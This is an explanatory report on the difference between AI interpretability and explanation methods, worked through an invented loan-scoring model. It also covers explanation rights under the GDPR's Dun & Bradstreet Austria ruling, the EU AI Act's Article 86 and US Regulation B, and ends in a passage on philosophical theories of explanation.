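# Interpretability as a goal and explanation methods as means

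## What interpretability is and how it differs from an explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) model or one of its decisions. An explanation is information that one party gives another to answer a question about the model or the decision. A bank that turns down a loan may owe the customer an explanation of why its software scored the application as it did. Researchers in explainable AI have built many techniques that compute material for such explanations, such as a weight for each factor in the decision or a slightly different application that the software would have accepted. These explanation methods are a means of helping somebody understand, and a method can run exactly as designed without achieving that goal.

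Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model or decision. They use "explanation" for the many ways of exchanging information with different stakeholders about how a model works or the grounds for a particular decision. They drew this distinction because they thought machine-learning researchers had given "explanation" a new meaning. Most of the field used the word for a simplified copy of a complicated model, while philosophers, lawyers and psychologists already had a large literature in which it meant something else. They add that people who ask for explanations of AI want everyday ones, which are partial and need not cite scientific laws.

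Interpretability in this sense has no single value for a given model, because people differ in what they can follow. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, defines interpretability as how far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, an event or an account. An explanation can fail, as when the applicant reads the lender's letter and understands no more than before. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which information is an explanation only if it contributes to a particular person's understanding in a particular context, so the letter would not count. The looser usage makes it easier to talk about bad explanations. Other definitions exist, and none has won general agreement.

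### A loan model, and how a model becomes a black box

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes numbers describing a case and computes an output, such as a score, a label or a prediction. A computer trains the model by adjusting the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples reasonably well, whereas in conventional software a programmer writes the rules. A lender, for instance, can train a model on old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, then apply it to new customers.

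The examples below use a small invented model with three inputs: income and debt, both in thousands, and the number of payments the applicant has missed.

score = 20 + income − debt × (1 + missed payments)

The lender approves any application that scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 2 missed payments. The bracket comes to 3, so the debt lowers the score by 30 points. The score is 20 + 40 − 30 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan.

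Anyone comfortable with school arithmetic can see what this model does, even though the effect of debt depends on missed payments. A debt of 10 lowers the score by 10 points for a borrower who has never missed a payment and by 30 points for this applicant. Real models are far larger. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes internal states that can consist of millions of features, with dependencies like the one between debt and missed payments. Nobody can keep all of that in mind, even with every number written down.

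People call a model a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three causes: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the observer lacks the technical training to read them, or the nature and scale of machine learning make them opaque. If the lender keeps its loan formula secret, the model is a black box to the applicant even though the arithmetic is simple. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but it would hardly help an applicant who cannot read algebra. If the lender replaced the formula with one that had several million interacting terms, publishing it would not help even a statistician very much.

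So the same system can be a black box to one observer and fairly clear to another. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey in October 2026 that gives some evidence of this. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed themselves, against 24% for systems they had bought. For the bought systems that mattered most to the business, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These figures are firms' descriptions of their own practice, mostly from 105 full responses, and nobody checked whether staff could predict or account for what their models did. Still, the gap is large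 enough to suggest that a lender that buys its scoring model may understand it little better than its customers do.

Building a model in-house does not guarantee that anyone understands it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants said the traditional emphasis on understanding how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. In effect, they proposed managing a model without understanding its inner workings very well. This may be sensible for risk control, but it does not tell a refused applicant why they were refused.

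### From a method to understanding

Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan, and the real model is too large for anyone to read off the answer. An analyst runs an explanation method on it. The method's output might be a table of weights, a picture with some areas highlighted, an alternative application or a second, simpler model. The analyst uses that output to draw up an explanatory statement, which is a sentence, figure or picture that answers the applicant's question. The applicant reads the statement and, if things go well, comes to understand the refusal. Two links connect the computation to the applicant's understanding, one from the method's output to the statement and one from the statement to the applicant.

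Much writing on explainable AI does not separate these stages, particularly when the output is an approximation model, a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate a complex one. Researchers often call the approximation the explanation. Mittelstadt finds this confusing and prefers to treat approximation models as tools from which people can derive explanatory statements. In the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors compared them to a do-it-yourself kit. An expert can use the kit to work out what would happen if an input changed, or why one result occurred rather than another, but a customer who receives it has only the parts for an explanation.

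Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineers but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where the limits lie, so the theory's falsity outside them does little harm. A person who receives a table of approximate weights from a lender usually doesn't know where it stops being accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to giving approximations to people who lack that knowledge, but they do not conclude that approximations are worthless. Specialists who know the limits can learn more from an approximation than from an explanation of a single decision.

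The link from output to statement can break even when every calculation is right. Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example from image classifiers, models that label what is in a photograph. One common way to measure how much a region of the photograph matters is to remove it and see how much the output changes. But a pixel can't simply be removed from an image, so the method's designers have to choose a value to replace it. If they choose grey and the photograph shows an elephant, replacing a grey patch of the elephant changes nothing, so the output stays the same and the method reports that the patch has zero importance. If they use a blurred copy of the photograph instead, the colours remain but the fine texture is lost, so texture seems to be all that matters and colour seems to play no part.

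Both runs are correct as computations. But the grey version does not support the claim that "the classifier ignores the elephant's skin", because it shows only that replacing grey with grey has no effect. A sound statement has to say how much a region mattered relative to a specific substitute. The same problem comes up with loans. To measure how much an applicant's salary mattered, an analyst has to compare it with some other salary, and it is unclear which one.

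An explanation can also fail to help a person understand a decision, even when it gives more detail. The FCA's research note *Credit where credit is due* describes an experiment that tested whether consumers given different kinds of explanation could spot errors in a credit-scoring algorithm's decisions. Some errors came from incorrect data about the borrower and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic. The type of explanation significantly affected how well participants judged the decisions, and its effect varied with the type of error. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA research note on AI's role in credit decisions*, people who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in their ability to judge its decisions but on average judged them worse.

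This is one experiment in one setting, and its results varied between error types, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule against detail. But participants performed worse even though they felt they understood more. A lender that only asked its customers whether the explanation helped would have concluded that it did and missed the drop in performance.

*See What I Mean?* (2025), which models the mental steps involved in reading an explanation, distinguishes understandability, a property of the explanation, from understanding, which occurs in the reader. Whether the reader understands depends on the display, the reader's goal, and what the reader already knows, including how to read a colour scale. *GFGE* makes the related point that two people can interpret the same display differently.

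In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in financial firms' use of AI, and National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had assumed their AI outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the regulator is also concerned about firms that give technical explanations consumers cannot follow. In those cases the explanation method may have worked and the explanation may have been true.

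### What an explanation can be about

A request to explain a model may concern either its functionality, meaning how it computes its outputs in general, or its behaviour, meaning why it gave a particular output. For the loan model, an explanation of functionality might be "Income raises the score one for one, and each missed payment makes the whole debt count once more." An explanation of behaviour might be "You scored 30 because your two missed payments made a debt of 10 count three times." The applicant could understand the second explanation without seeing the formula. Mittelstadt observes that, for models in general, explaining what led to an output does not strictly require knowing every weight and dependency inside the model.

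Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers every case the model might be given, while a local explanation covers a single decision. A person can understand the whole loan model by following every step to every possible outcome, but Mittelstadt notes that this is practical only for relatively simple models with few features and interactions. For larger models, the realistic aim is to understand a part, such as one set of weights. To understand a single decision, it can be enough to identify one feature value that had a critical influence.

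Studies of functionality tend to cover the whole model, while studies of behaviour tend to cover single decisions, but behaviour can also be studied on a broad scale. For example, an auditor can compare refusal rates across ten thousand applications without examining the model's internal workings.

Mistakes about scope are easy to make because a statement that is true of one region of a model looks just like a statement about all of it. For applicants with no missed payments, the formula reduces to 20 + income − debt, so the lender approves anyone in this group whose income exceeds their debt by at least 30. The applicant in the example has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and would expect approval after reading this rule. But the applicant has missed payments, so the rule doesn't apply, and the lender refuses them with an actual score of 30. The applicant can't know that the rule excludes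 people with missed payments unless someone says so.

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. It can mean the act of explaining or the product of that act, which is the information conveyed. Philosophers have argued at length over how the two relate. Mittelstadt leaves the dispute open but concludes that whoever designs an explanation has to consider both what information it contains and how that information reaches its audience. For example, the sentence about a debt counting three times is a product that can be printed in a refusal letter or spoken over the telephone. These are different acts of explaining, because the applicant can immediately ask what "counting three times" means only over the telephone. *In Terms of Explainability* describes explaining as a social process in which information passes in both directions until the need is sufficiently met, which fits the telephone call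 much better than the letter.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein, on whom Mittelstadt draws, distinguishes correct explanations from good ones. For example, the lender could send the applicant the full formula with the three numbers filled in. All of it would be true, but it would be useless to many applicants. Conversely, a fluent and satisfying sentence can give the wrong cause. An explanation's truth and its success in communicating need separate checks, because doing well on one is no evidence about the other.

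### What transparency about the institution adds

Suppose the applicant now understands the loan model perfectly. There is still a good deal the formula cannot reveal: where the lender got its record of missed payments, whether anyone tested the model on different groups of borrowers before using it, who is responsible if the record is wrong, and how to challenge the decision. Mittelstadt files these under transparency, by which he means information about how people and organisations design, test, deploy and govern a system. Interpretability concerns the system itself. (The word is slippery. In the 2019 paper "transparency" referred to the inner workings of the model, a usage that remains common among computer scientists.)

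A Massachusetts case shows why the difference matters. In July 2025, the state settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over its use of AI underwriting models, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the company had used such models to decide eligibility, loan terms and pricing. The Attorney General alleged that the company had failed to mitigate the risk of disparate harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants and borrowers. Because this alleged failure concerned a risk spread over many people, an applicant given a flawless explanation of one refusal would not have learned of it or had any reason to suspect it. The remedy was also institutional, requiring the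 company to develop and maintain a detailed governance structure.

Mittelstadt describes several standard documents that organisations can use to disclose this sort of information. Documentation for a data set records where the data came from, how people collected and cleaned it, and what gaps it has. A "model card" describes a trained model's intended uses and how its performance varies across demographic groups. An algorithmic impact assessment is a list of questions that a public agency answers before it buys a system, on matters such as fairness and outside review; the Canadian government has adopted a version for its own procurement. The applicant would not learn from any of these documents why the score was 30.

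Each kind of information depends to some extent on the other. A regulator who audits the lender may need explanations of particular decisions to find out whether the lender follows its own policies. To explain a past decision, the lender must have kept the applicant's income, debt and payment record as they stood that day, along with the version of the model that processed them, because no explanation method can recover these from the refusal alone.

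## Establish who is asking and what they need to know

The refused applicant, a regulator, one of the lender's engineers or the loan officer who has to tell the applicant may all ask the lender to explain its model. An answer that suits one of them can be useless to another, so before choosing an explanation method, the lender has to find out who is asking, what they want explained and what they will do with the answer.

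### What each asker has to be able to do afterwards

Affected people, such as loan applicants, patients and job candidates, usually ask about a single decision, such as why a lender turned them down. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, a review of European, American and British policy documents, note that these people might need an explanation to contest the decision or to get a better result next time, which researchers call recourse. The two aims can call for different facts. To contest the refusal, the applicant in the loan example needs to know that the lender's file shows two missed payments, because the file may be wrong. If the file is right, the applicant can't undo the missed payments, and it would help more to know that an income of 60 instead of 40 would have raised the score to 50, which is enough for approval.

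Developers want to know why a model makes mistakes, such as refusing people who would have repaid. They need an explanation of the model's functionality because they have to be able to repair it. Suppose the lender's database stores the code 99 whenever it has no payment history for a customer. The model treats the code as 99 missed payments, so a customer with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 20 + 40 − 10 × 100 = −940. A letter that gave "missed payments" as the reason would describe the model accurately, and the customer could dispute it. But the developer needs to trace the absurd score back to the code and then find every other customer with the same problem.

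Developers of larger models may need to look much further inside them. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of interpretability research on language models, describes work in which researchers located and edited the parts of a model that held a particular fact. Few customers or regulators would find an explanation at that level useful.

Regulators and auditors tend to ask about many decisions at once, such as whether a model treats some groups of applicants worse than others or whether it is ready for use. They need answers that let them approve the system, demand changes or impose a penalty. Calderon and Reichart point out that a regulator might only need to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups, which does not require knowing the cause of every decision. But if the model performs worse for one group, the auditor has to ask about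 causes, because the gap might come from faulty records, the formula or real differences in income and debt, and each calls for a different remedy.

Professionals who work with a system, such as loan officers and physicians, have to decide whether to accept its recommendation in a particular case, override it or look for more information. They need an explanation of that recommendation and some idea of how reliable the model is in similar cases. Professionals often have information that the model doesn't. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant missed two payments because of a fault in the bank's own payment system. If the explanation shows that the model recommended rejection because of those missed payments, and not because of low income, the officer can tell that the fault is relevant.

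The officer may also have to pass the explanation on to the applicant. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that explaining AI is usually teamwork, in which several people contribute expertise and a human intermediary conveys the result to those affected. Explainable AI is more commonly pictured as software that explains itself directly to its user. If the paper is right, the loan officer needs a fuller explanation than the one the applicant will hear, because the applicant will have follow-up questions.

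Job titles are only a rough guide to what people need to know. A lawyer for a consumer group may first ask why the lender refused one client and later ask about thousands of refusals. A scientist who uses a model to study lending may want to know about borrowers, not the lender's software. Some people need no explanation. Mittelstadt notes that how a model reached its output may be irrelevant in low-risk uses, where errors have little or no impact. He also lists drawbacks of explaining, including the loss of commercial secrets and the chance that people will use what they learn to game the system. A lender therefore has some reason to tell each person what they need to know rather than publish everything.

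### Questions about causes, responsibility and fairness

Once we know who is asking, we still need to establish what they want explained. In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI, published guidance that divides explanations into six types by what they explain. Mittelstadt summarises the types, and the table applies them to the loan refusal.

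| Type of explanation | What the applicant might ask | Where the lender would find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did I score 30? | The model and the applicant's figures |
| Responsibility | Who runs this system, and who can correct a mistake? | Staff roles, contracts and complaints procedures |
| Data | What information about me did you use, and how? | The application file and records of the training data |
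| Fairness | Does the model treat people like me worse? | Results for different groups, and a standard of fairness |
| Safety and performance | How often is the model wrong? | Tests on past loans |
| Impact | How will this system affect my chances of getting credit? | Evidence about what happens to people after a decision |

Most explanation methods address the rationale, because they compute what led to an output. Responsibility is a question about the institution, so the answer has to come from the lender's records.

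Fairness questions are harder to separate from causal questions, because they may be partly causal themselves. The loan formula has no input for sex, so a woman and a man with the same income, debt and payment record always get the same score. That answers an applicant who asks whether the model would have scored a man with her figures differently. She may instead want to know whether the lender refuses women more often than men. The formula isn't enough to answer that, because women who apply may have lower incomes on average. The lender would need to compare refusal rates. Somebody would then still have to decide which differences are unfair, and no explanation method supplies the standard for that.

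Applicants do not label their questions this way. "Why did you refuse me?" may be a request for the cause, a complaint about discrimination or a demand to speak to whoever made the decision. If the lender guesses wrong, it can send an accurate answer to the wrong question. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that current explanations may create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for decisions escape proper scrutiny. A lender would create a similar illusion if it sent a chart of factor weights, even a correct one, to an applicant who had asked who checked the payment record.

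### Who receives explanations in practice

The best-known early evidence comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), for which Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. They found that most explanation methods in use served machine-learning engineers debugging models, and that the people affected by those models seldom received the explanations. The study was small and came before the spread of large language models, so it is better treated as history than as a description of practice in 2026.

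Calderon and Reichart studied a different and much larger body of material, retrieving more than 14,000 research papers. They used a language model to select about 2,000 relevant papers and classify the methods in each. Its classifications agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. Researchers outside the field of language processing, whom Calderon and Reichart treat as users rather than developers of language models, showed less interest in models' internal components. They often chose SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. Nearly half of the papers from outside the field used explanations in ordinary language.

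This supports the view that developers and other users want different things. But Calderon and Reichart think SHAP and LIME are popular outside the field partly because they come with easy-to-use software, so a researcher's choice of method may reflect convenience as much as need. Published papers are also a poor guide to what lenders send their customers.

More recent field studies focus on people who work with AI. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed practitioners about their goals and methods, and found that judging the quality and effectiveness of explanations was one of their main difficulties. Customers probably find this no easier than the people who produce the explanations. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) held twenty interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between April and November 2025. It asked participants whether they mainly used a system's outputs,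 developed or validated models, or oversaw projects, and then for which tasks explanations mattered more to them. Asking about roles first makes sense because people in these three roles use explanations differently.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine used only inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read directly. The other 34 applied explanation methods to trained models, and nine of these also used interpretable models. When asked how they checked that their explanations were correct, some of those who used only interpretable models replied that the model was interpretable by design. That may be a good answer for a researcher, but it doesn't help a customer who can't read the model.

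None of this work shows whether affected people receive more explanations now than in 2020, because most respondents build, study or use AI in their jobs. The law matters more to customers than to engineers because customers have less influence over what a company chooses to explain, and the law can oblige the company to answer.

### The refused phone contract: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2023 Nannini and colleagues complained that the GDPR set no baseline for what type of explanation was sufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union supplied much of that baseline in its 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

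The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated CK as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret.

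In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but the court found that this did not enable her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B supplied no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

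CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out what exactly D&B must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

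The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all produced by the same calculation, so that she could check what D&B told her. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice in 2022. Before ruling on it, the Court of Justice decided another credit-scoring case, *SCHUFA*, in December 2023. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, explains that under *SCHUFA* a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A credit agency can therefore owe a customer an explanation even though a phone company sent the refusal.

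On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people subject to wholly automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The judges reasoned that the rights to express a view on such a decision and to contest it lose much of their value if the person can't understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the calculation is complex.

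The Court held that a company can't fulfil its duty merely by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Disclosing the formula, which was near the top of the expert's list, would therefore not have been enough on its own. A description of every step leaves the reader to work out which of several hundred steps decided the outcome.

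The judges did suggest that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for D&B to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and there are several ways to compute one. The lender in the loan example could write, "If you had missed no payments, you would have scored 50 and we would have approved the loan." The applicant would learn which entry in the file was decisive, and so which one to dispute, without seeing the formula.

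The Court did not say that such a statement is always enough, and it left the assessment to the Vienna court. The explanation must also concern the procedure the company actually used. D&B's account of equal weighting accompanied a favourable score, but the phone operator had refused CK because of an unfavourable one. If the Vienna court finds that there were two different results, D&B must explain the difference.

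The English text of the judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used it. The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the Court's reasoning better. A bare list of data ("income, debt, missed payments") would satisfy the judgment's narrower wording but give the applicant very little basis for challenging the decision.

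The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret. But a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, doesn't have to give the disputed information directly to the customer. It must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, though the balancing should not end in a refusal of all information.

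Under this arrangement, a customer and a court can receive different accounts of the same model. The customer gets a short statement to use in contesting the decision. The court, with an expert's help, can examine the formula, the factor values and other people's scores to check whether that statement is true. The weakness is that no outsider checks unless someone brings a dispute. Arthur Cox suggests that companies may be able to avoid handing over technical details if they have a simple explanation ready. This is reasonable advice and would benefit customers, but it also means that a simple, false explanation could go unchecked if it satisfied the person who received it.

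### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

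Several conditions apply. The deployer must have based its decision on output from a high-risk system of a type listed in Annex III to the Act, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the invented loan model would be too.

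Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR often will. It probably adds most when a person makes the decision with a model's help, because the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer reads a score of 30, looks through the file and then refuses the loan, the refusal may fall outside the GDPR right, although *SCHUFA* narrows this gap by covering scores that a company relies on heavily. Article 86 would require the lender to tell the applicant what part the score played. An explanation method run on the model can't show this, because it depends on what the officer did with the score.

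The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, even if another company built it. The British survey suggests that some firms poorly understand the models they buy, and a lender in that position will need the supplier's help to answer.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and no different date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. On that basis, the right already applies. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules in Chapter III that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. An applicant could argue that the lender's model is plainly of a type listed in Annex III. The lender could reply that no listed system is legally high-risk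 until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument seems stronger, since Article 86 refers to high-risk systems and not simply to systems in the Annex, but the text does not settle the question.

Under the same regulation, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in service before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On this wording, a bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and leaves its design alone could stay outside the Act, including Article 86, for as long as it uses the model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For now, a European borrower who wants an explanation has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under the Act.

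### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American law takes a different approach, which predates modern machine learning and applies whether or not a lender uses AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or disclose the right to receive them. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under a passage of the regulation quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score, as in "You scored 30 and needed 50."

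The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. Under it, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

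The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the loan example, "missed payments" and "amount of debt" would probably be enough. The applicant would not learn that each missed payment makes the whole debt count one more time, or that a clean record would have led to approval.

The CFPB also accepts more than one way of identifying the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. The choice of average can change which factor comes first. Suppose another lender awards separate points for income, debt and payment record, and gives an applicant 12, 5 and 8. People who only just passed average 15, 14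 and 10, which puts debt first, with a shortfall of 9. All applicants together average 20, 12 and 11, which puts income first, with a shortfall of 8 against 7 for debt. Both rankings are correct and lawful, but the applicant would try to fix different things depending on which one the lender used.

Neither comparison works well for the invented loan model, because the model doesn't assign separate points to missed payments. The lender would need another method, which the CFPB allows if it produces substantially similar results.

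An applicant may also receive a second list, of the key factors that lowered their credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four of these factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, and the CFPB warns that disclosing them does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal.

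The CFPB stated in its 2022 circular 2022-03, quoted by the American law firm Krieg DeVault, that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of its sample forms. The withdrawal did not change the regulation or the official interpretation, which still requires lenders to give the actual reasons. A lender that can't identify those reasons has no obvious way to comply, whatever technology it uses.

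The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons, so that duty remains in force in December 2026. One change eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results for different groups. An American applicant can still learn which factors led to a refusal, but Regulation B now offers less to someone who asks whether the lender's model disadvantages a whole group.

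### Whether the law requires information or understanding

In the US, a lender's duty is mainly to give information. A few accurate phrases are enough, and the CFPB accepts that the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB does advise against long lists, which shows some concern for the reader. But a lender can satisfy the rule even if the applicant reads "length of residence" and can't tell whether it was too short or too long.

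The GDPR duty comes closer to requiring understanding. The Court of Justice of the European Union judged explanations by what they enable a person to do, and it rejected the formula, however complete, because people could not use it. The judgment requires an explanation in an intelligible form, but it does not require D&B to test whether CK has understood it. In the terms introduced earlier, the company has to provide understandability, whether or not understanding follows. If CK had received a clear letter and misread it, D&B would probably have met its duty.

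That raises the question of who has to find the letter clear. The GDPR requires clear and plain language, particularly when a company addresses a child, so the standard depends partly on the audience. But it does not specify how far a company must adapt to an individual adult who reads poorly or has never seen a credit file. Article 86 also requires the deployer's explanation to be "clear and meaningful" without specifying whether an average borrower or the particular person asking has to find it so.

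## Decide how complete the explanation must be: why no scientific law is needed

Once the lender knows that the applicant wants the reason for one refusal, it must decide how much to tell them. "We refused you because you missed two payments" leaves out the applicant's income and debt, the formula, the threshold of 50 and everything about the computer that did the arithmetic. Every explanation leaves something out, so the lender needs a way to tell which omissions matter.

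Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how complete an explanation must be, and much of the argument concerns whether it has to include a scientific law. Mittelstadt and colleagues drew on that debate to claim that people who ask for explanations of AI want everyday ones, which need not cite laws. The claim holds up fairly well, but their reasons for it need some correction.

### The covering-law model

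Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, proposed a strict standard that shaped most of the later debate. To explain something, in their view, is to deduce it from premises that include a general law. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, because the law "covers" the case at hand. It has four conditions:

1. The description of what happened must follow logically from the premises.
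2. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must fail without them.
3. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by experiment or observation.
4. The premises must be true.

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands, leaving more room for the mercury, and the level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass, so the level rises. Some premises describe the situation: the tube is glass, it contains mercury, and it is now in hot water. Others are laws about how heat travels and how materials expand. Together they imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

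Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition requires an explanation to be true, not just strongly supported by evidence. Otherwise, they argued, an explanation could be correct one year and incorrect the next, when new evidence turned up. They thought it more natural to conclude that it had never been correct. If the lender's file is wrong and the applicant never missed a payment, then "because you missed two payments" was never a correct explanation, however reliable the file looked. The lender would still be correct to say "because our file shows two missed payments".

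The second condition depends on what a law is. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, contrasts "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Both may be true, but only the first supports conclusions about what would have happened in other circumstances. The oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure, but Robert Crocker would not have gone bald if he had joined the school board. For the same reason, being on the board can't explain why a member is bald. Hempel admitted that these remarks didn't define a law, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a definition.

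Hempel thought a deduction from laws helps us understand an event by showing that, given the circumstances, we should have expected it. (He later added a statistical version, in which the premises only make the event highly probable.) Hempel and Oppenheim said that a fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the premises in time. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

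The loan refusal meets most of the model's conditions. The applicant's figures, the formula and the threshold together imply the refusal. The premises are testable, and they are true if the applicant's file is correct. The second condition, that the premises include a law, is harder to meet. The formula serves as the law in the deduction, and unlike the sentence about the school board, it supports conclusions about other circumstances. But the lender made it up and could replace it at any time. To satisfy the condition strictly, the lender might have to explain the refusal by the physics of its computer, which would not help the applicant.

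### The inkwell

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that people constantly give complete explanations without citing any law. In his best-known example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents it, someone's knee hits a desk and the inkwell tips over. The single sentence "The impact of the knee on the desk tipped over the inkwell" explains the accident without mentioning a law.

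Hempel quotes a longer version, in which the ink runs off the table and ruins the carpet. Scriven argued that a caveman could explain the damage as confidently as a physicist. He also doubted that anyone could state the relevant law. A candidate such as "If you knock a table hard enough, a loosely placed bottle will spill" is too vague, and "hard enough" seems to mean little more than "hard enough to spill it".

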